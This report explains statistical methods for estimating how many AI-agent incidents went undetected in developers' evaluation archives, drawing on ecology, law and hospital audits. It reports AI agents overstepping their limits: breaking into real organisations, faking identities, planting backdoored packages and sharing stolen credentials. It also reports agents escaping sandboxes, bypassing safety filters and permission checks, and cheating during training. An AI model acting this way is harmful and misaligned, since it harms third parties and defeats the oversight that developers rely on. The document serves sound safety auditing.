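An auditor who finds four incidents knows only that there were at least four. Estimating the total also requires some measure of how good the search was, such as how much of the archive it covered or how often its reviewer overlooks an incident. The formulas are simple, and several come from ecology and epidemiology, where researchers estimate how many animals or patients went unrecorded. But each formula depends on assumptions that can easily fail for rare AI incidents.

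### Reading only part of an archive

Before July 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Suppose *k* transcripts contain a break-in, and a random sample contains a share *f* of all transcripts. The sample misses each of the *k* with probability 1 − *f*, so it includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

The four incidents that Anthropic eventually found involved seven runs. If the company had sampled 5% of its transcripts (an invented figure), the chance of including at least one of the seven would have been 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would have had to sample about 35% of its transcripts.

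Even a sample that happened to include an incident would have revealed little about the total. Four of the seven runs attacked the same company and made up one incident, so a 5% sample had about a 19% chance of including it. The other three incidents were single runs, each with a 5% chance of being included. The chance of catching all four incidents was about 1 in 43,000.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every incident it reads. If the reviewer's recall is *r*, *f* becomes *fr*, and at 80% recall the 30% chance falls to about 25%. The formula also assumes that every transcript is equally likely to enter the sample. Anthropic has said its monitoring work before July missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". All seven runs took place in an outside partner's test environments, so the true chance may have been well below 30%.

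### When the recall is known

If a search with recall *r* finds *k* incidents, the total is about *k*/*r*, so the search missed about *k*(1 − *r*)/*r*. For example, a search that finds four incidents missed about one if its recall is 80%, about four if it is 50%, and about 16 if it is 20%.

The recall used in the estimate has to cover the whole search, not only the last step. In a hypothetical search, the auditor's collection includes 90% of the incidents, the filter flags 80% of those, and the reviewer recognises 70% of the flagged incidents. The overall recall is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, so finding four incidents suggests that the search missed about four more. Using only the reviewer's 70% would give an estimate of fewer than two missed incidents.

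With so few cases, chance also has a large effect on the estimate. If a search with 50% recall finds four incidents, the best estimate is that it missed another four. But if there were 15 incidents in total, the search would find four or fewer about 6% of the time, so the auditor could not confidently rule out 11 misses.

The formula is useless when a search finds nothing, because it then gives zero misses whatever the recall. *Catching One in Five* describes a company whose automatic check passed all 100 test conversations with a food-ordering agent, although a person who read them confirmed 23 separate faults. The check failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule, so a pass was not evidence that a conversation had no other faults.

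### Sampling what the filter rejected

Lawyers have a standard way to check for missed records, called an elusion test. In US lawsuits, each side may have to hand over its relevant emails, which it often finds with search terms. In an elusion test, the side that ran the search reads a random sample of the documents it did not hand over. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, in which the two sides disagreed about whether one of them, Deal Genius, had handed over all its relevant emails. According to the decision on FindLaw, a January 2023 order required Deal Genius to redo part of its search and then run an elusion test.

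If the sample contains no missed records, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the share of rejected records that contain an incident. If that share is *p*, the chance of reading *n* rejected records and finding no incident is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher share, the sample would include at least one incident more than 95% of the time, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.

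Anthropic's filter left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. The table shows how many of them could still contain an incident if someone read a random sample and found none.

| Transcripts read | Upper limit on the number missed |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 472,000 |
| 300,000 | About 4,700 |
| 30 million | About 46 |
| 122 million | About 10 |

3,000 clean readings would not exclude a figure near 472,000, though such a figure is very unlikely because victims would surely have noticed some of so many break-ins. Random sampling cannot rule out a handful of incidents in an archive of this size unless the sample is a large part of the archive.

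These limits also assume that the reader notices every incident. If the reader has a recall of *r*, the limit becomes 3/(*nr*), so halving the recall doubles the limit. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) adjusted for recall in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, where they looked for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent could read it. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they needed about 75 transcripts that human readers had found clean, assuming humans notice 80% of flaws, or about 120 that an AI scanner had found clean, assuming a recall of 50%. The formula gives the same numbers, since 3/(0.05 × 0.8) is 75 and 3/(0.05 × 0.5) is 120.

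An elusion test is much more informative when relevant records are common. Suppose a company has 100,000 emails, of which 10,000 are relevant, and its search finds 8,000 of these and nothing else. Reading 3,000 of the 92,000 rejected emails would turn up about 65 relevant ones. The company could then estimate that the search missed roughly 1,500 to 2,500 relevant emails, which puts its recall between 76% and 84%.

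In the invented archive from the first section, by contrast, the filter found eight incidents and missed two among 99,000 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would miss both incidents about 94% of the time. In that case, the upper limit would be 99 missed incidents, and the auditor could say only that recall was at least 7%, when it was really 80%. Lawyers have the same difficulty when very few documents are relevant. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic-evidence specialists, warns that random sampling becomes increasingly burdensome in such cases.

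Lawyers also sample documents that a reviewer read and rejected, because Sidley's definition of the "null set" includes them. An elusion test of Anthropic's unflagged transcripts alone would check the filter but not Claude's review of the flagged ones. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only unreviewed documents can overestimate recall.

### Sampling more where incidents are likely

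In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the archive into groups (strata) and reads a larger share of the groups most likely to contain incidents. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important categories. They also suggest reading runs that ended near a message limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps.

Because the sample no longer resembles the archive, auditors have to weight each incident they find by the number of transcripts it represents. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and auditors read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones. They confirm 20 incidents in the flagged group and find one in the unflagged group.

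| Group | Transcripts | Read | Incidents found | Each find stands for | Estimated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 25 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 25 | 1 | 36 | 36 |

The estimated recall is 80 out of 116, or 69%. Without the weights, it would be 20 out of 21, or 95%. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but it depends heavily on the one incident that readers found in their sample of the unflagged group. If they had found none there, the estimate would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 53%.

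Mohl and colleagues used this design, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They calculated that a usable estimate of recall requires about 100 confirmed violations, which they found hard to collect. They estimated that one scanner for broken tools had a recall of 74%, but the true value was probably between 42% and 100%. Fewer than 100 real break-ins by AI agents were known in 2026, so this method cannot yet measure a reviewer's recall on them.

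Stratifying can still narrow where missed incidents might be. Suppose 200,000 of Anthropic's unflagged transcripts came from long hacking tests that the model failed. If someone read 20,000 of them and found no incidents, the upper limit on missed incidents in that group would be about 28. The other 471.8 million transcripts would remain as uncertain as before, and the auditor would need a separate reason to think break-ins there are unlikely, such as the agents having no network connection.

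An auditor can also use importance sampling, which sets each transcript's chance of selection according to a risk score. If the score is wrong, the sample will concentrate on the wrong transcripts. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) therefore combines importance sampling with stratified sampling, so that the auditor reads some transcripts from every stratum, even those the score rates as safe.

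### Planting incidents

The formula for missed incidents can directly use a recall measured with planted break-ins. In the earlier example, a reviewer found 40 of 50 planted cases, which gave an estimated recall of about 67% to 89%. If the same search had found four real incidents, it would have missed an estimated 0.5 to 2 others.

Planting cases seems to limit the number of incidents a search could have missed far more tightly than random sampling does. If a search with 80% recall finds no real incidents, there are unlikely to be even two, because it would miss both only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Reading 3,000 random transcripts still allows for up to 472,000 missed incidents, while planting 50 cases appears to allow for one or two.

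Almost all of this difference arises because the calculation with planted cases assumes that real incidents are no harder to find than planted ones. Random sampling requires no knowledge of what missed incidents look like. The calculation with planted cases also assumes that misses are independent. If the filter always misses one unfamiliar kind of attack, the search could miss 20 such attacks as easily as one. Mohl and colleagues used artificial flaws only while developing their scanners, and measured final performance on natural transcripts.

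Planted cases test both the filter and the reviewer if the auditor puts them in the original archive, but only the reviewer if they are put among transcripts the filter has already flagged. Anthropic's July search would have missed any cases planted in the batch it overlooked, but the people running the search could not have planted any there because they had left the batch out by mistake. It is therefore better for the teams that run the evaluations to plant the cases, without telling the searchers where they are.

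### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations. They net some fish, mark and release them, and check how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first search finds *n*₁ incidents, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* incidents appear in both, then the second search found *m*/*n*₁ of the first search's incidents. If its recall, the share of all incidents it found, is the same, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

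*Hepatitis A surveillance* (Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to two lists of hepatitis A cases in Catalonia from 2011 to 2015. Doctors had reported 547 cases and laboratories 216, with 105 on both lists. The paper used Chapman's version of the formula, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which reduces the bias in small samples. The estimate was 1,121 cases, with a 95% interval of 985 to 1,258. The two lists together contained 658 cases, so about 463 cases were on neither.

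The method requires that the population does not change between searches, that researchers can match cases across the lists, that every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and that the lists are independent. Carmona and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.99 as evidence of independence, where 1 means no connection between the lists. But they calculated the ratio from their own estimate of the missing cases, which they made by assuming independence, so it would have been close to 1 even if the lists were dependent.

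The third condition also looks doubtful, because the doctors' list covered children much better than adults. Separate estimates for the two age groups add up to about 1,350 cases, more than the upper end of the interval for the whole population. Carmona and colleagues also estimated 1,120 cases using a model that adjusts for age and other characteristics.

The calculation looks reassuring for Anthropic's searches. The July search found three incidents, and the wide search in September found four, including the same three. The formula gives 3 × 4/3, or four incidents in total, which would mean the two searches together missed none. Chapman's version also gives four, with a margin of error of zero.

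That precision is misleading. The July search did not cover the transcripts that contained the January break-in, so it could not have found it. Both searches also looked for signs of internet access, so both would probably have missed an incident that left none, and their overlap would still have looked perfect. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that the method underestimates the total when a case on one list is also more likely to be on the other, which happens when two searches tend to miss the same kinds of incidents.

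Anthropic also knew about all four incidents when it designed the wide search. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) describes such cases as "precaptured" and compares them to fish that a researcher keeps from the first catch and adds to the second. The overlap between the two catches then reflects what the researcher carried over, not how many fish are in the lake.

The effect can be seen in data from *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013), in which two teams looked for injuries caused by medical care in the same 350 records from a Swedish hospital. Working separately, the teams found 151 and 99 of the 160 injuries identified in the whole study. If each of the 160 was on at least one team's list, 90 were on both, and Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 166, which means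 both teams missed about six. Each team then reviewed the injuries that only the other had found, and their totals rose to 155 and 137. The same calculation now gives about 161, so the estimated number missed falls from six to one, although nobody had searched any new records.

Adding more searches does not necessarily solve the problem. Jones and colleagues tried 11 models on three overlapping lists of people with serious drug problems in England. Four of the models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. In *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008) found 68 events with five methods, but no two methods found the same event, so the basic formula would divide by zero.

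An AI developer could run a fairer test with two teams that do not share their findings, one searching transcripts and the other network logs. The estimate of missed incidents would probably still be too low, because a noisy break-in leaves obvious traces in both kinds of record and a quiet one may leave few in either. But if each team found several incidents that the other had missed, the developer would have good evidence that more remained undetected.

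### Correcting a rate for reviewer errors

If the aim is to measure how common a behaviour is, the auditor can correct the reviewer's flag rate without checking every flag. The usual formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of harmless records that the reviewer correctly passes:

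true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a reviewer flags 1% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.995. The true rate is 0.005/0.795, or about 0.63%. In 100,000 runs, this would mean about 629 with the behaviour. The reviewer would catch 503 of those and wrongly flag 497 harmless runs, which together make the 1,000 flags. (If people check every flag and remove the false ones, the specificity is effectively 1 and the true rate is simply the confirmed rate divided by the recall.)

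*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to AI reviewers, using a calibration set of human-labelled examples to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The correction can be small for common problems. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. On 200 labelled skills, it had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, which gives a corrected rate of 26.5%.

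When a behaviour is rare, a small error in the specificity can greatly change the estimated true rate. In the invented example, a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.995 would lower the estimate to zero, and 0.999 would raise it to about 1.1%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* estimated its specificity from 137 harmless skills, far too few to tell such values apart.

This matters for some of the rates that Anthropic published in September. A classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for five models. If the classifier caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 2% of the other episodes (both figures are invented), a flag rate of 2.5% would mean a true rate of about 0.6%. Comparing models would still be informative if the classifier had the same error rates on each.

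The correction becomes unstable when the reviewer is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the denominator is then small, so the margin of error can grow sharply. If the reviewer guesses at random, the denominator is zero. The correction can also give a negative rate when the flag rate is lower than the reviewer's usual false alarm rate. If the reviewer flags nothing, the formula never gives a rate above zero, however many incidents exist.

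In a stratified sample, a reviewer may make more mistakes on the high-risk records that the auditor has oversampled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends accounting for this by measuring the reviewer's errors on a sample drawn in the same way as the main one and applying the same weights to both.

### What hospitals learned from reading patient records

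Hospitals have done far more than AI developers to measure what their reporting systems miss. Staff are supposed to report adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. To find out how many go unreported, researchers use fixed criteria to identify adverse events in a sample of patient records, then check whether each one appears in the hospital's reports.

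The search usually has two stages. In the Global Trigger Tool, a widely used method, nurses or pharmacists check each record for triggers, such as the use of an antidote. If they find one, they investigate whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor makes or confirms the final decision.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) applied the tool to 795 randomly chosen records from three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 20 random records a month for four years at a Swedish hospital. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared records from 14 Dutch hospitals with staff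 reports, formal and informal complaints, and legal claims.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has made two similar comparisons for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They are *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the detailed figures for the 2025 report.

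| Study | Sample | Adverse events | Already in the hospital's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | 795 records | 393 | 4 (1%) |
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 5,375 records | 498 | 18 (3.6%) |
| Rutberg and colleagues | 960 records | 271 | 17 (6.3%) |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 | Not given in the summary | About 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 | 299, with hospital replies on 266 | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear |

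The lowest figure may be too low. Classen and colleagues credit the trigger tool with 354 events, an automated check of billing codes with 35 and voluntary reports with four. These add up to 393, which suggests that the study counted each event under only one method, even if more than one had found it. The study's main conclusion does not depend on this, because a more detailed review at one of the hospitals also found that voluntary reports had caught none of the affected patients.

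The rise from 14% to at least 35% may not reflect better reporting, because the 2012 figure covers only incident reports, while the 2025 figure also includes other surveillance. Hospitals had found 54% of the captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% by monitoring patients in real time.

A reporting system can receive many reports and still miss most events. The Swedish hospital's system received 24,834 reports over the four years, but matching individual cases showed that it caught about 6% of adverse events, because most reports concerned something else. If the sample was representative, about 36,000 adverse events occurred in the same period, so a manager comparing that total with the number of reports might have guessed that the system caught about two thirds. An AI developer that handles thousands of alerts a month could overestimate its detection rate in the same way.

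Staff often left events out because they did not regard them as reportable. In the 2012 study, 61% of all harm events went unreported for this reason, and another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. In the later study, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Serious events were no more likely to be in the hospitals' systems than temporary injuries, so the systems were missing serious cases as well as trivial ones.

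These percentages can't be applied to AI agents, so they don't show, for example, that there are 20 unknown break-ins for every known one. Hospitals can measure their misses with a few hundred records because adverse events are common. Classen and colleagues found at least one in about a third of admissions, whereas Anthropic found seven affected runs among 481 million transcripts. The two Swedish teams' results show that even careful record review has limits, and Classen and colleagues regard their total as a minimum because staff may not have recorded some events.

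AI developers could still copy the method for common, less serious violations. Suppose a developer draws 2,000 agent transcripts at random and reviewers find that an agent broke a sandbox rule in 60 of them. If the monitoring system had raised an alert for nine of these, its recall for such violations would be about 15%, and probably between 8% and 26%. The developer could use this estimate to judge how much to trust a month without alerts, but not to work out how many serious break-ins the system had missed, since agents might leave more traces during those or hide them better.

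## What unnoticed incidents imply for risk estimates

The 2026 searches could support three conclusions about risk, each partly right but about a different group of runs. The first is that serious incidents are rare, because hundreds of millions of transcripts contained only four. The second is that records nobody has searched probably hold more. The third is that the break-ins have little bearing on ordinary use, because they happened in hacking tests with the normal safeguards off.

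### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

The argument that serious incidents are rare has four premises:

1. Anthropic's widest scan covered about 481 million transcripts.
2. The scan would have found most of the serious incidents in them.
3. It found only four.
4. The runs in that archive are like the runs whose risk is in question.

The scan's recall is unknown, but even a scan with low recall would find many break-ins if they were common. If one transcript in a million contained a break-in, the archive would hold about 481 of them, and a scan that caught only 10% would have found about 48. The scan found seven, so for break-ins to be that common, it would have to have missed more than 98% of them.

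The premise that the runs are alike is much weaker. As this table shows, the rate depends almost entirely on which runs an analyst includes in the denominator. The UK AI Security Institute's counts cover any unauthorised action against real people or organisations, including actions less serious than a break-in.

| Population | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's wide scan | 7 of about 481 million | About 1.5 in 100 million |
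| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 of 9.2 million | About 8 in 10 million |
| Hacking evaluations searched in July | 6 of 141,006 | About 4 in 100,000 |
| The institute's hacking challenge, all models | 10 of 122 | About 8 in 100 |
| The institute's hacking challenge, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | About 21 in 100 |

The highest rate is about 14 million times the lowest.

The low rate is the right measure of how likely a transcript drawn at random from Anthropic's archive is to contain a break-in, which is useful for planning a search. But potential victims care about the total number of break-ins. One developer's models caused at least four in the first seven months of 2026, and also running millions of harmless tasks lowers the rate without reducing that total.

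### How often models do harm in a faulty test

A more useful estimate separates the environment from the model:

rate of harm = how often agents meet dangerous conditions × how often they do harm when they meet them

Anthropic estimated the second factor by building a replica of the misconfigured test. The model received a capture-the-flag task on a realistic simulated internet, and could solve it only by going outside the stated scope. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceived a person, or broke into a third party's system.

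Claude Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so in 33% and 31%. Both are a clear improvement on Mythos 5 but not on some older models, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%. (Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order of the models, because the results depend on details of the auditor.)

Suppose that one run in 10,000 meets such conditions (an invented figure). Mythos 5 would then do severe harm in about 8 runs in 100,000, and Mythos 5.1 in about 3. If the conditions later became as common as one run in 100, the rate for Mythos 5.1 would rise to about 330 in 100,000, which is about 40 times the earlier rate for Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5.1 is the better-behaved model. A low rate in old records is therefore a poor forecast if agents are about to get harder tasks or wider access.

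The 82% is probably too high for a real test with the same fault, because the auditor kept adjusting the situation to provoke misbehaviour, which a fixed environment would not do. Mythos 5 also believed in every harmful run that at least part of the situation was fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people in it for bots or actors. These beliefs were correct in the replica, so some of the behaviour may be less worrying than it looks. But Mythos 5 expressed the same belief when it attacked real systems. The institute's 21%, from a test with a real internet connection, suggests that the true figure can be much lower than 82% and still far above any of Anthropic's archive-wide rates.

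Anthropic does not know how often the dangerous conditions occur in deployment, so it cannot use the replica to estimate how often harm will occur. The replica only shows how a model behaves after something has gone wrong.

### Why runs in one faulty environment are not independent

The seven harmful runs have too much in common to count as seven separate pieces of evidence. All of them took place in one partner's test environments, and the January run reached the internet by the same route as the internal research model. Four of the seven attacked the same company. In that company's system, Opus 4.7 found accounts with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. One run may therefore have changed what later runs found.

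In a hypothetical example, a developer runs each of 100 test environments 1,000 times. One environment has an open internet connection, and agents break into real systems in 10 of its runs. Across all environments, the rate is 10 in 100,000 runs.

The break-ins depend on a fault in the environment, and the developer has observed only 100 environments, one of them faulty. The true share of faulty environments could easily be anywhere from 0.03% to 5%. If it is 1%, 100 new environments have a 37% chance of including no faulty ones and a 26% chance of including two or more. If the runs were independent, the developer could be fairly confident that the true rate was between 5 and 18 break-ins per 100,000 runs, and another 100,000 runs would almost certainly include at least one.

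Periods without incidents are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the number of runs suggests. A developer might complete 100,000 runs without an incident only because every environment happened to be sealed, and the next fault could then produce a dozen incidents in a week.

OpenAI's agents were even less independent, because they helped one another. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them on the message board for the others. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. Counting this as 700 harmful runs would exaggerate how often agents start such attacks, but a count of one incident wouldn't show how quickly one agent's discovery spread.

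### What unsearched records may hold

Anthropic's July review found three break-ins almost as soon as the company looked. Other developers, testing firms and government testers also have records of agents at work. If those records resemble Anthropic's and nobody has searched them, they probably contain incidents too. Casar wrote in his September letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

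The main problem with this argument is selection bias. Anthropic began with hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have got online, which is where break-ins were most likely. Extrapolating from the July search, which found three incidents in 141,006 runs, would have given an estimate of about 10,000 for the wide scan. The scan found no new ones of similar severity.

Publication adds a second bias, because a company that searches its records and finds nothing has little reason to announce it. The searches that outsiders hear about therefore probably found more incidents than most.

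However, the wide scan is a reason to expect fewer unnoticed incidents mainly in records that are unlike hacking tests. The batch Anthropic overlooked in July came from hacking tests, and it contained a break-in. One case doesn't establish a rate, but it makes similar unsearched batches at other organisations worth checking. Casar had asked which models, evaluation types and time period the 141,006 runs covered, and complained that Anthropic had not fully answered. Outsiders need those details to work out which similar records might remain unsearched.

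The scan's result also covers only cases "of similar or worse severity", so there may be lesser ones. OpenAI's review of its old training runs suggests that these are common. In one run, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to the place where the hidden copy was stored. It then obtained the program and copied it into its answer, and training rewarded it for this. OpenAI discovered new forms of cheating like this one only when it went back to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

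Unsearched records therefore almost certainly contain more minor violations, and there are probably more break-ins among other organisations' hacking tests. The evidence does not support the claim that ordinary records contain many undiscovered break-ins.

### Whether hacking tests reveal anything about ordinary use

Both companies argue that the incidents are a poor guide to how their products behave. Their case can be set out in three steps:

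1. The agents that broke into real organisations were taking hacking tests, with the usual safeguards off.
2. Ordinary users rarely ask for a cyberattack, and the safeguards are on.
3. Break-ins are therefore much less likely in ordinary use than in the tests.

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario", in which very persistent models faced impossible tasks and received messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Some of the agents could also reason for far longer than any OpenAI product allows. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

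After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's products could cut this rate to less than a hundredth of its original level. This is the best evidence for the argument, because the experiments changed the setting but kept the hacking task. However, OpenAI says the rate "can" drop this far, which may describe the best case. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another. It also gives no starting rate. A hundredfold drop would leave one run in 200 if the rate started at 50%, but one in 10,000 if it started at 1%.

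Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and expects its product safeguards to catch most of it if it occurs. It also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. These results are reassuring about the released models, though they also show that flawed training could produce a model that attacks.

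Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its assurance about product safeguards while the company withheld the logs. Anthropic has since published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can now check part of that assurance.

A more serious objection is that some of the behaviour began outside hacking tests. The OpenAI agents that probed the package server and left a note on it in early May had been given ordinary tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet. Anthropic also tested its models on software engineering, data engineering and system administration tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

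These results concern attempts to cross a boundary, which are much less serious than stealing a stranger's data, and they come from tasks that Anthropic made impossible on purpose. The companies can fairly reply that the worst behaviour still requires an unusual combination of conditions, and that the newest models do better. But tasks can also be impossible by accident, as OpenAI's spreadsheet task was, so hacking tests differ less from ordinary work than this reply implies.

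Rates from real internal use are low but hard to compare. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launched helper agents with the checks off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and a long run can contain a thousand of them. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the cases were spread randomly across responses, almost 10% of thousand-response runs would contain at least one. If the cases were concentrated in a few runs, far fewer runs would contain any.

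The argument from ordinary use is therefore fairly strong for customers who use a finished product with its safeguards on, but much weaker for the developers' own work. OpenAI acknowledges that training runs and evaluations often lack the safeguards of its products, and its agents first learned to misuse the package server during such runs.

### METR's collection of incidents

The best evidence that doesn't come from hacking tests is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public collection that held 44 cases as of June 2026, before the summer's disclosures. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The collection defines "incident" broadly, as any case in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention, so cheating on a task can qualify.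 It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (reports published with new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 cases from public sources happened during real use, which suggests that agents also overstep when nobody is testing them. These cases were generally much less serious than the break-ins of 2026.

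An AI grader scored each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level the agent stays within its task, and at the highest it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent showed some overreach and some deception. In five, it did something that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely.

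METR's collection cannot show how often incidents occur. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. The other cases came from an AI agent's search of public documents. Anthropic supplied seven times as many of these public cases as OpenAI, but this may only mean that it publishes more about its models' faults. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

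None of the agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents "if applied". That qualification is important because transcripts can go unread, as happened at Anthropic. The finding is also partly circular, because an incident that left no evidence could not have entered the collection.

### Clean records in company risk reports

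In their risk reports, AI companies cite the absence of serious incidents as one reason they consider their models safe enough to use. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its earlier models. Anthropic had seen that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of the model had occasionally tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic did not think this behavior made serious harm much more likely.

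Outside reviewers also rely on the absence of known incidents. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By then, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a stranger's machine during a test before release, and the transcript was unread in Anthropic's archive. METR's statement was still correct because it was about public use, but the model's record looked cleaner than it was, and neither METR nor Anthropic could have known.

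Anthropic's next report, in August, raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It covered events up to 15 July, eight days before the company began searching its old evaluations. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the argument works. Anthropic divides misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. The risk from each is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent.

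Most of the low ratings depend on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If models can't misbehave in secret, a lack of observed misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it. For harm that could still be reversed, Anthropic also argues that a model would probably have to try many times, some attempts would be monitored, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then step in.

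Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replied by pointing to the three break-ins that Anthropic had missed and asked, "So, are you sure you would notice?" His question weakens the later steps of the argument, because an agent that leaves clear evidence is caught only if somebody is looking, and nobody was looking during those tests. It does not refute the claim about covert capabilities, because the models in those incidents hid nothing from their developer.

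An analyst can use Bayes' rule to work out how reassuring a clean record should be. Suppose the analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is causing serious incidents, and then a search finds none. The table shows what that probability should fall to if a misbehaving model would have caused one incident by now, and if it would have caused five, each of which the search could miss independently.

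| Recall of the search | Suspicion left, one incident | Suspicion left, five incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | Less than 0.001% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 18% | 13% |
| 0% (nobody looks) | 20% | 20% |

A clean record is strong evidence of low risk when recall is high, but it changes the risk estimate very little when recall is 10%. Before July 2026, Anthropic's recall for break-ins in its hacking tests was close to the value in the table's bottom row.

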